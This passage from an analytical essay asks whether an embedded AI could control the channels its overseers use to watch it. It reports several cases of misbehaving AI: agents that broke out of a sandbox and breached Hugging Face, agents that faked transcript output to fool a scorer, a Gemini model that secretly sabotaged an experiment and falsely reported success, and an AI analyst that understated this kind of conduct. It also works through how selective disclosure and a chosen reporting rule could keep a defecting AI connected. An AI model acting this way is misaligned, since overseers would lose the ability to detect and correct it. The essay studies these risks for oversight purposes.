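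Zlotnick adds that items of evidence can be independent under one hypothesis but not under another. The League's channels could easily be like this. If the AI is loyal, the log and the alert queue miss different things, but if it is defecting, both may show no warning for the same reason.

Suppose the AI completely controls the forty summaries, and a loyal AI would include a false alarm about itself in one summary out of fifty. The probability of forty summaries in a row without an alarm would then be about 45% for a loyal AI and 100% for one that suppresses every alarm. Seeing forty such summaries would double the chance of defection, from 10% to 20%. If a loyal AI raised a false alarm in only one summary out of a thousand, the chance of defection would rise only to 10.4%. The chair would need to learn the normal rate of false alarms from a source other than the AI, and to be sure that they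 did not come in clusters.

Silence from a reliable channel also loses value as evidence over time. Zlotnick observes that a hypothesis about a government's current policy is not quite the same hypothesis a month later, because governments change their minds. Similarly, a lack of warnings from the channel in January is evidence about what the AI was doing then, but much weaker evidence about whether preparations began in February.

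### When silence should count as bad news

The chair can also ask the AI to produce a particular record. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, failing to answer such a request is strong evidence against whoever received it.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, the buyers know that he knows, and he can withhold information but cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he does best to state the exact number.

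In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the items. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those. The chair's morning summary is similar. If the AI, wanting to look loyal, picks forty of three hundred alerts, the chair should assume the other 260 are no more reassuring than the least reassuring one in the summary.

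These results would help the League a good deal if they applied. The chair would ask for the access log of the disconnection plan, and an AI that failed to produce it would in effect have confessed. But the chair has to know the log exists. Milgrom says his model assumes that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that making the amount of data uncertain could remove this assumption, but leaves that work to others.

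Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's earnings. Later research studied readers who do not know how much evidence the other side has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the simple case of a seller who tests his product but sometimes gets inconclusive results. He announces good results and withholds bad ones. The buyer cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one, so silence does not prove that the product is poor, and the buyer slightly overrates a poor product.

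Suppose the League's AI, if loyal, always shows the chair a clean log when there is one. If it has defected, it has no clean log and cannot forge one, so it reports that the log is missing. If loyal systems lose logs 5% of the time, a missing log raises the chance of defection from 10% to 69%. If they lose logs half the time, the chance rises to only 18%, and if they lose them 90% of the time, to 11%. The more often logs go missing innocently, the less the chair can conclude from a missing one. The League's AI maintains the audit settings, so it could make missing logs common long before it defected.

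People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory recommends. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and they predicted fairly accurately how the receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. A faction gets hardly any such feedback, perhaps only once, when its ally defects.

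### Persuasion by a rule announced in advance

A sender can also mislead by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this can sway a receiver, even one who knows exactly what the sender is doing. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Thirty of every hundred defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if she gets no further evidence, and convicts thirty if she gets complete evidence.

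The prosecutor can do better by designing an investigation that points to all thirty guilty defendants and thirty of the seventy innocent ones. He must report the result honestly. When the investigation points to a defendant, the chance of guilt is one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts sixty people, although she knows that only thirty are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

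The same arithmetic works for an AI that wants to stay connected. Suppose 120 factions have systems like the League's, and 36 of the systems, or 30%, are defecting. Each chair will disconnect a system if the chance of defection is above 20%. With no reports, the chairs disconnect all 120. With full and honest reports, they keep the 84 loyal ones. Suppose instead that the reporting rule gives an all-clear to every loyal system and to 21 of the 36 defecting ones, and raises an alarm about the other 15. An all-clear then means a 20% chance of defection, since 21 of the 105 cleared systems are defecting. The chairs, reasoning correctly, keep all 105, including those 21.

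This works only if the sender chooses the rule openly beforehand and cannot depart from it later. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where that is roughly true. American law requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider the results of a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A foreign backer that fixed the AI's reporting rule in software the League could inspect might come close to meeting this condition.

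The AI itself probably would not keep to the rule. A defecting system has no reason to be one of the fifteen that raise an alarm. If nothing holds it to the rule, it will give an all-clear too, and a chair who expects this will learn nothing from an all-clear. The chairs' estimate of the chance of defection then returns to 30% for all 120 systems, and they disconnect every one. So an AI that cannot bind itself may be less persuasive than one that can, at least to a chair who reasons this way. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their committed sender does at least as well as a sender in any other kind of communication, so their result is an upper limit on what an AI could achieve against a rational chair, but not against a trusting one.

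Among later papers that weaken the commitment, *Credible Persuasion* (2022) lets the sender secretly change its rule as long as the overall mix of messages stays the same. A chair who checks only that the AI raises about three alarms a month is relying on this sort of commitment. The AI could raise three alarms about forgetful clerks, stay quiet about the disconnection plan, and still pass the check. A calm report is presumably worth most to the AI when there is something to hide, so it would gain from the switch. It would gain nothing if a calm report were worth the same to it on every occasion.

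*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more tests privately and hide the results. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many and showing all the results, even if the tests are uninformative. If the receiver is uncertain enough about the number, and the sender could gain by running more tests and showing only the good results, the sender always does worse than it would with full commitment.

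Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the sender. They find general conditions under which a sender who cannot commit does as well as one who can, even though it tests in private and shows only the results it likes. In their example, a buyer initially thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good and will adopt it if that chance is at least 75%. The number of tests the seller can run varies from one to several and averages two. He repeats the same test and shows one favourable result if he gets any. Taken at face value, that result would mean an 83% chance that the product is good. The buyer allows for the tests he has not seen, lowers his estimate to 75%, and buys. The two papers differ partly because they make different assumptions about what a receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure.

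In both papers, the sender cannot forge a result. This assumption fits a drug company better than the League's AI, which keeps the log the chair would use to check it. The papers' results therefore apply to the League only for records that the AI can withhold but cannot rewrite.

### Would silence convict every ally?

Calm summaries do not prove that an AI is loyal, but they are not grounds for suspicion either, since loyal AIs and loyal human allies produce them too. A chair who suspected every quiet ally could never trust any ally, and would repeat the mistake Moscow made in 1943, when it decided that its best spies in Britain were part of a British deception.

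In the calculations, silence lowered the chair's initial 10% suspicion in every row of the table except the last. Silence from a channel that the AI fully controls barely counts against the AI and does not count in its favour, so the chair's estimate stays close to where it started. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it leaves every prior belief unchanged, which happens when the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is. He contrasts this with a system whose failure rate is unknown, where a period without failure is good news. A quiet month in the guard's notebook is similarly good news about the kinds of defection that would bring someone to the server room door.

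The chair also cannot become more suspicious both after an alarm and after silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow base their theory on the fact that a rational person's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the person's current belief. If silence raises suspicion, an alarm must lower it. In the last row of the table, an alarm would clear the AI, since an AI that suppressed everything would never have let one through. The rise in suspicion after silence is also limited. If a loyal AI would be quiet nine months out of ten, one quiet month can multiply the odds of defection by at most 1.11.

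The 10% starting estimate is more open to question. Zlotnick accepts that there is "no escaping some starting estimate", and the result depends heavily on it. With four channels suppressed, a chair who starts at 1% ends the quiet month at 0.7%, while one who starts at 50% ends it at 40%. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the foreign backer's interests or the AI's behaviour before the League installed it. A chair who was willing to run a 10% risk at the start has no reason to disconnect the AI after a month of silence on channels it controls, but the silence doesn't justify giving it the guard's notebook to summarise.

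## AI systems that handle the evidence about themselves

The second premise of the argument from control is that an embedded AI ally is part of, and controls, the channels its faction would use to monitor it. A list of the places where organisations use AI does not settle whether this premise is true, because an AI system could summarise a thousand reports a day without ever handling one about its own conduct.

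### Armed forces

Armed forces have bought AI for several of the jobs it does in the League. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. That summer the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December the department opened GenAI.mil, where its roughly three million staff could use a commercial AI system, at first Google's Gemini, for research and paperwork.

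The contracts paid for prototypes, so they are evidence of interest more than reliance. GenAI.mil gave staff access, but outsiders can't tell from that how many officers read a machine-written summary without opening the source documents. Maven comes closest to routine use, since NATO bought it for its operational headquarters.

All these systems mainly handle material about enemies or the office's own business. Misreading a satellite photograph would be a serious failure, but not the kind the premise describes. Armed forces seldom publish who keeps such a system's access logs or who sorts the alerts about it, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these systems is in the position of the League's AI.

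### Anthropic's agents and their monitors

AI companies are a better test case because they use their own systems for much of their engineering and have to monitor them. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task largely by itself, editing files and running programs.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, every action that one of these agents tries to take first goes through an automated monitor, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 of the billion or more it checked that month. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and selects roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About fifty of those reach a person.

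The League's alert queue works the same way on a tiny scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts. If both figures describe the same stage, the system reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one or two million. No staff could read them all, so automatic sorting is the only practical way to find the worst cases. But if the automated review wrongly ranks a transcript low, a person will see it only if someone also samples the discarded transcripts.

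Here the use is routine and the reports are about the AI's own conduct, which confirms the part of the premise about the AI's position. It is less clear whether the agents also control the channel, because the monitor runs separately from the agent it watches. The monitor would withhold reports for the agent only if the two shared an aim, and whether AI systems have stable hidden aims at all is an open question. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that what Anthropic and OpenAI publish is not enough for outsiders to judge how well this kind of after-the-fact monitoring works.

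### Claude's ratings of Claude

Anthropic also used its own models to measure how much of its research they were doing. In September 2026 it published an index based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, where no human takes part. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

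Anthropic's models produced the ratings by reading internal work records, including Slack messages. So an AI system supplied a figure that governments and the public may use to decide how closely to watch AI systems. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

An AI acting to reduce its supervision might rate its own part too low. A model could also rate its part too high by mistake, for example by accepting a confidently worded status message as accurate. The 26% figure is not evidence of either. Anthropic could look for distortion by asking people to rate a sample of the same records without seeing the model's answers, then checking whether the differences all ran in one direction. Auditors would have needed a similar comparison to find out whether Ana Montes had slanted her papers on Cuba.

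Asking people instead can also be unreliable, because even honest employees can misjudge how much an AI speeds up the work. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its models were helping with the work. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its size and wording and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

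As of May 2026, Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared programs, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. If that code includes the programs that record what agents do, Claude helps choose what data they collect, as the League's AI does when it maintains the audit settings.

Code has an advantage over a summary, though, because a suspicious engineer can still read it a year later. The difficulty is finding time to do so, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more. This shows that Claude has had the opportunity to distort a record or weaken a monitor, and that the people who would notice have more to read than before, but it doesn't show that Claude has done either.

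### Four reasons for a late warning

Several largely unrelated problems can keep an organisation from finding out in time what its AI has been doing. Sometimes the records are good but people are slow to notice or act on them. Sometimes the records are missing or incomplete, or nobody has connected them. An AI may also conceal what it did, for instance to get a better score in a test. The argument from control describes another case, in which an AI preparing to turn on its users might filter their reports to protect that plan.

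These cases can look identical from outside because in each one the person in charge hears nothing. Filtering to further a plan takes the most evidence to establish, because someone has to show that the AI recognised which reports would give it away and withheld them in order to act against the people it worked for.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

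OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what the company's staff saw and when. Much of the account embarrasses the company, which makes those parts easier to believe.

On 12 May, during training and two months before the attack, an agent that could not access a file it needed left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the store became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.

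On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage of the store. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet realize that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

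OpenAI therefore had an unmistakable indication two weeks before the break-in, but no warning by Grabo's standard, because the judgement that something was badly wrong never reached a person who would act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's account does not place an AI between the responders and those leaders, and the responders' report got lost among people, much as the evidence on Cuba did in 1962.

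### From the break-in to the discovery

Agents had reached the internet again within a day of the restart, and by that evening they had built a new message board. They got into Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. By then agents had read 956 secrets from the company's own stores, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to use these credentials against the tool, and it is unclear whether they would have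 let an agent change what the tool reported. Even so, the agents had come close to controlling one of the few monitoring channels that were working.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had evidently been investigating the same incident separately, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly the next day.

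Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the cancelled credentials his favourite detail. His chronology agrees with OpenAI's report, but it comes from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, so the separate confirmation comes from Hugging Face's own technical account. Fortune (2026) quotes one of the people who worked on that account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and reports that the person thought it had moved rather cautiously. This matches OpenAI's claim that the agents were only trying to solve the test, and Hugging Face, as the victim, had little reason to make excuses for them.

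OpenAI took nine days after the first intrusion, on 11 July, to connect it with its own agents. By then Hugging Face had known of the break-in for at least four days. If Hugging Face had kept poor logs, OpenAI would still have known from the stolen credentials alone that something had happened, but not that it was a break-in already under investigation elsewhere.

### Who held the records

OpenAI had the most detailed records, including the security alerts, the contents of the message board and transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Models of this type write out intermediate steps before they act, in text that researchers call the chain of thought.

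OpenAI let three outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts.

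Apart from published material, everything the researchers studied came from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, in practice 7 to 13 July, and could redact information that was not already public. The researchers state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they say so. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their assignment. Their reading was independent, but the company under investigation had selected the record. By the definition used here, the channel was still independent of the agents, because people at OpenAI selected the material.

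The analysis was not entirely independent of OpenAI's models, however. The transcripts were so long that the researchers gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

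In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to check, thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues saw no outright lie from either analyst, and no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the behaviour.

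This may be the closest real counterpart to the League's morning summary. An AI read evidence about how AI systems, including its own model, had behaved, and its account understated what they had done. A careless analyst would have written much the same paragraph as a protective one. The researchers could correct it because they had the original transcript, but someone with only the write-up would have had no reason to ask for the transcript.

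### Tampering, and whom it was meant to fool

The agents also tried to falsify some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts appear innocent. More than 96 transcripts, just over 7%, contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. The fakes that Greenblatt and his colleagues saw were all small trials and easy to spot. Agents altered some logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the researchers did not see any agent change the transcripts' source.

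OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is compatible with the 7% figure if OpenAI means that the logs themselves stayed intact, because an intact log can still contain a false output.

The agents did all this to pass the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. Both investigations found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

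That is only partly reassuring, because a company uses test scores to learn what a model can do, and a false score misleads whoever reads it, whether or not the agent had a reader in mind. So the case is good evidence that AI agents will try to gain control of a channel when they expect it to carry bad news about them. These agents worked together over several days and had some technical success. The case is much weaker evidence for the argument from control as a whole, because the agents wanted to hide their cheating, and no one has found that they did so as part of a plan against OpenAI.

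The warning came late mainly because of people. The tampering did not hide the message board, which responders had seen in June. Gaps in monitoring also contributed, since the agents' reasoning existed but OpenAI was not systematically monitoring it in this kind of research work. It had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff. The company now says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the claim concerns a case the company already knew about, and in June a human team had the essential facts and let the run continue.

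### Access to Medicare

OpenAI took longer to report an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

These dates support only the conclusion that detection was late. They don't establish whether the company had no record of the access or had one that nobody looked at, and they are not evidence that an AI hid anything. At least ten days of the delay came after OpenAI knew. During that time, the effect on the Australian government was the same as if an AI had withheld the report, but a company and its staff made the choice.

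### Astra's shorter reasoning

Investigators could establish what the agents in July were trying to do largely because the agents had written it down. When OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. This means that a monitor can learn less about what Astra will do by reading its reasoning. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that nobody intended this.

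OpenAI adds that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try, so it shows that the model has the ability but gives little indication of how often it would use it unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. On present evidence, Astra leaves poorer records of its reasoning, but nothing shows that it withholds that reasoning to protect a plan.

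Poorer records still weaken later evidence, just as a missing log proves little if loyal systems often lose logs. A model that normally wrote out its reasoning at length would attract attention if it suddenly stopped, but once brief or absent reasoning is normal, a monitor can infer almost nothing from it.

Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Her claim is more convincing as a point about warning than as a comparison of harm done, which is hard to defend because the agents in July broke into a real company. Without that insight, monitors can still read a model's actions, such as copying a file or opening a connection. But an action is often the first step of what they wanted to prevent, whereas written reasoning can show the intention while there is still time to stop it.

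## How far the espionage comparison fits an AI

The third premise of the argument from control is that a defecting AI would use its position to keep the evidence from the faction. MI5, Felfe and Philby all did this, but only because certain conditions held. Some of those conditions would be easier for an AI to meet, and others would be harder.

### The conditions for success

MI5 had to capture or turn German agents one at a time, and Felfe had to get into the right section of his service. The League, by contrast, gave its AI four jobs when it installed it. An embedded AI can therefore gain control of most of the relevant channels far more easily than a spy can, but only if the faction gives it the jobs that control them. An AI that drafts summaries but doesn't handle the logs is closer to Ana Montes, who shared her work on Cuba with other analysts.

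An AI that handles the faction's messages can also get feedback easily. MI5 needed codebreakers to learn what the Germans believed, whereas the League's AI would see an officer's request for Tuesday's log because it routes the request. But it might not be able to tell whether the request was real, since someone in the League could have faked the clerk's log-in to see what the AI would do. MI5 never had to worry that the whole Abwehr was a test. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) designed five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it reasons about itself and its surroundings. None of the leading models they tried did well enough to concern them, but they ran the tests in 2025, before the current models came out.

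MI5 needed a weekly committee and, for GARBO alone, more than fifty volumes of files to keep its story consistent. An AI with a shared memory could make its reports to several offices agree within seconds. If each office used a separate session with no shared memory, the AI could soon contradict itself. An AI that only filters information has less of a story to maintain, but filtering can still fail when someone asks a direct question.

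*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which this happened. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent on a fictional AI project and objected to one of the experiments. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini then secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had succeeded. Gemini admitted what it had done when the lead asked whether the summary left out any changes, whereas Philby did not confess for more than a decade after he came under suspicion.

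Patience is probably the hardest condition for current systems to meet. Felfe spied for ten years, but a language model normally starts each task with no memory of the last one unless the software around it supplies notes. In the simulation, Gemini learned about its earlier work and objections from its instructions and old messages. A plan kept in such notes can outlast a single task, but people can read the notes. A tendency that comes from training needs no notes, because every copy of the model starts with it. The faction can remove that tendency only by retraining or replacing the model.

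The watchers' stake in believing their source is loyal carries over to an AI almost unchanged, because it depends on the watchers rather than the source. Abwehr officers defended the agents who had made their careers. In the League, someone recommended the AI, the office is short of analysts without it, and the chair prefers to read that the night was quiet. MI5 had to give the Germans true information to gain their trust, whereas an AI earns trust by doing its ordinary work well.

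### What an AI can do that a spy could not

The League's AI combines the kinds of work that Ames, Montes and Hanssen did, and it also routes the messages. If the chair doubts the morning summary and asks another office to check it, that office may consult the same system.

Hanssen learned about the search for him from documents that investigators had already written. If the League's officers draft their messages with the AI's help, it can read an inquiry while they are still typing it.

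An AI acting for itself also has no handler to meet and no payments to deposit. Bank deposits helped to expose Ames, and a file from Moscow identified Hanssen. No foreign service would have a file on this AI's aims for a defector to sell. The AI would be easier to expose if it were working for the League's foreign backer, because some of the backer's staff would know about the arrangement and could talk.

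### What a faction can do to an AI

An AI works through computers, so a faction can copy its inputs, outputs and actions to a machine the AI cannot reach. Nobody had such a record of Philby's conversations with his Soviet contact. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of the cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, it did things that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the list includes only cases that somebody caught and reported, and METR cannot rule out much worse ones.

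A faction can also put an AI through the same situation many times, with its memory wiped between runs. Nobody could have tested Philby this way with Volkov's letter. Lynch and colleagues ran their sabotage scenario twenty times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid something once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though many of them interfered and told the team.

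These figures do not show how often the same thing would happen in a real office, because the researchers were looking for failures and developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a low rate might have failed in a slightly different version. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could pass many of them and still be dangerous.

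In another of their case studies, which is closer to the League's alert queue, models put false labels on transcripts to influence what happened later. This was also a simulation, but it shows that a model asked to sort evidence can misuse that role.

### Examining a model's internal workings

The CIA could only test Ames from outside. With a language model, researchers can also record and alter the numbers it computes as it works, although they understand only some of what the numbers mean.

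In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective or how it had trained the model. According to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three teams found the objective. Their methods included testing the model's behaviour, searching its training data and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

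Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator examined every model sixteen times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses each time. When it could only talk to the model normally, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the model under investigation to continue, and raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that read or altered the models' internal workings did worse than the best tool. One of them, meant to make a model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

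The results also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but gave hardly any advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stricter of two kinds of training against confessing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model with a reference version of itself. This works much better than earlier methods on models that learned from documents, but makes little difference on those that learned from conversations.

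The League might be able to use some of these methods even if its backer refused to let it examine the AI's internal workings, because the most successful ones only required prompting the model. But Sheshadri and colleagues told their investigator that the model had a hidden behaviour. The League doesn't know whether its AI has one, and if the AI is loyal, ten guesses would give the chair ten false suspicions.

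### Whether there is an aim to hide

The espionage comparison assumes an agent with a lasting hidden aim. Philby had one, but researchers disagree about whether AI systems have anything like his commitment. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the people in charge do not want.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's older o1 and o4-mini, in 400 simulated jobs. It varied whether the model had a long-term goal besides its task, how much pressure it was under, how much advice it got on pursuing the goal, and what its supervisors monitored. Giving a model a long-term goal increased scheming the most, though some scheming occurred without one. Several models schemed more when supervisors monitored only their actions. The models' written reasoning could reveal a scheme before they acted on it, but they sometimes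 acted covertly without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues got a very different result in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*. According to Elstner's summary, the models almost never schemed under normal conditions in four realistic settings, except for a Gemini model that schemed 3% of the time in one of them. Prompts the researchers wrote to make the models more independent and goal-directed could raise the rate sharply, but text taken from the prompts of real products rarely did.

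The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. Their scenarios are useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often models would scheme in an ordinary office. In both studies, most of the scheming followed a push from the researchers.

Critics had already objected to this kind of evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. That evidence included striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Later, one of the ape researchers studied his own recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

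Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and uses scenarios that encourage the model to misbehave. For example, if a model with conflicting instructions wavers over whether to shut itself down, they want researchers to check whether it would waver just as much over which dessert to recommend.

In one example Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model playing an assistant at a car company wrote positive comments about the company's research when asked to. When later asked to report any unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The researchers who tested it called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have considered the request unethical. The League's chair would have the same difficulty telling whether a missing log entry was deceptive.

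They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and later studies meet some of their objections. Ruan and colleagues compare conditions systematically, and Lynch and colleagues quote the most striking transcripts but also report how often a behaviour occurred. METR's list answers the complaint about leading scenarios, but the agents on it deceived people during particular tasks, which does not require an aim that outlasts the task.

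People also disagree about what this summer's incidents show. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming. He takes the incidents very seriously, partly because agents from several developers behaved similarly despite the companies' strong financial reasons to prevent it. But he thinks the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments at OpenAI. They could both be right, and a faction at war might also be reckless.

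Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggest that advanced AI systems will more often fail through inconsistency than by pursuing a wrong goal. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

They then calculate what share of the error is variance. Suppose the League gives its AI the same urgent alert thirty times, scoring each response 1 if the AI marks the alert urgent and 0 if it does not. If the AI marks it urgent 21 times, its average score is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so variance makes up 70% of the error. If the AI never marks the alert urgent, all of the error is bias.

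Hägele and colleagues gave several models science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually at least thirty times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance across attempts. This was true even between longer and shorter answers to the same question. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

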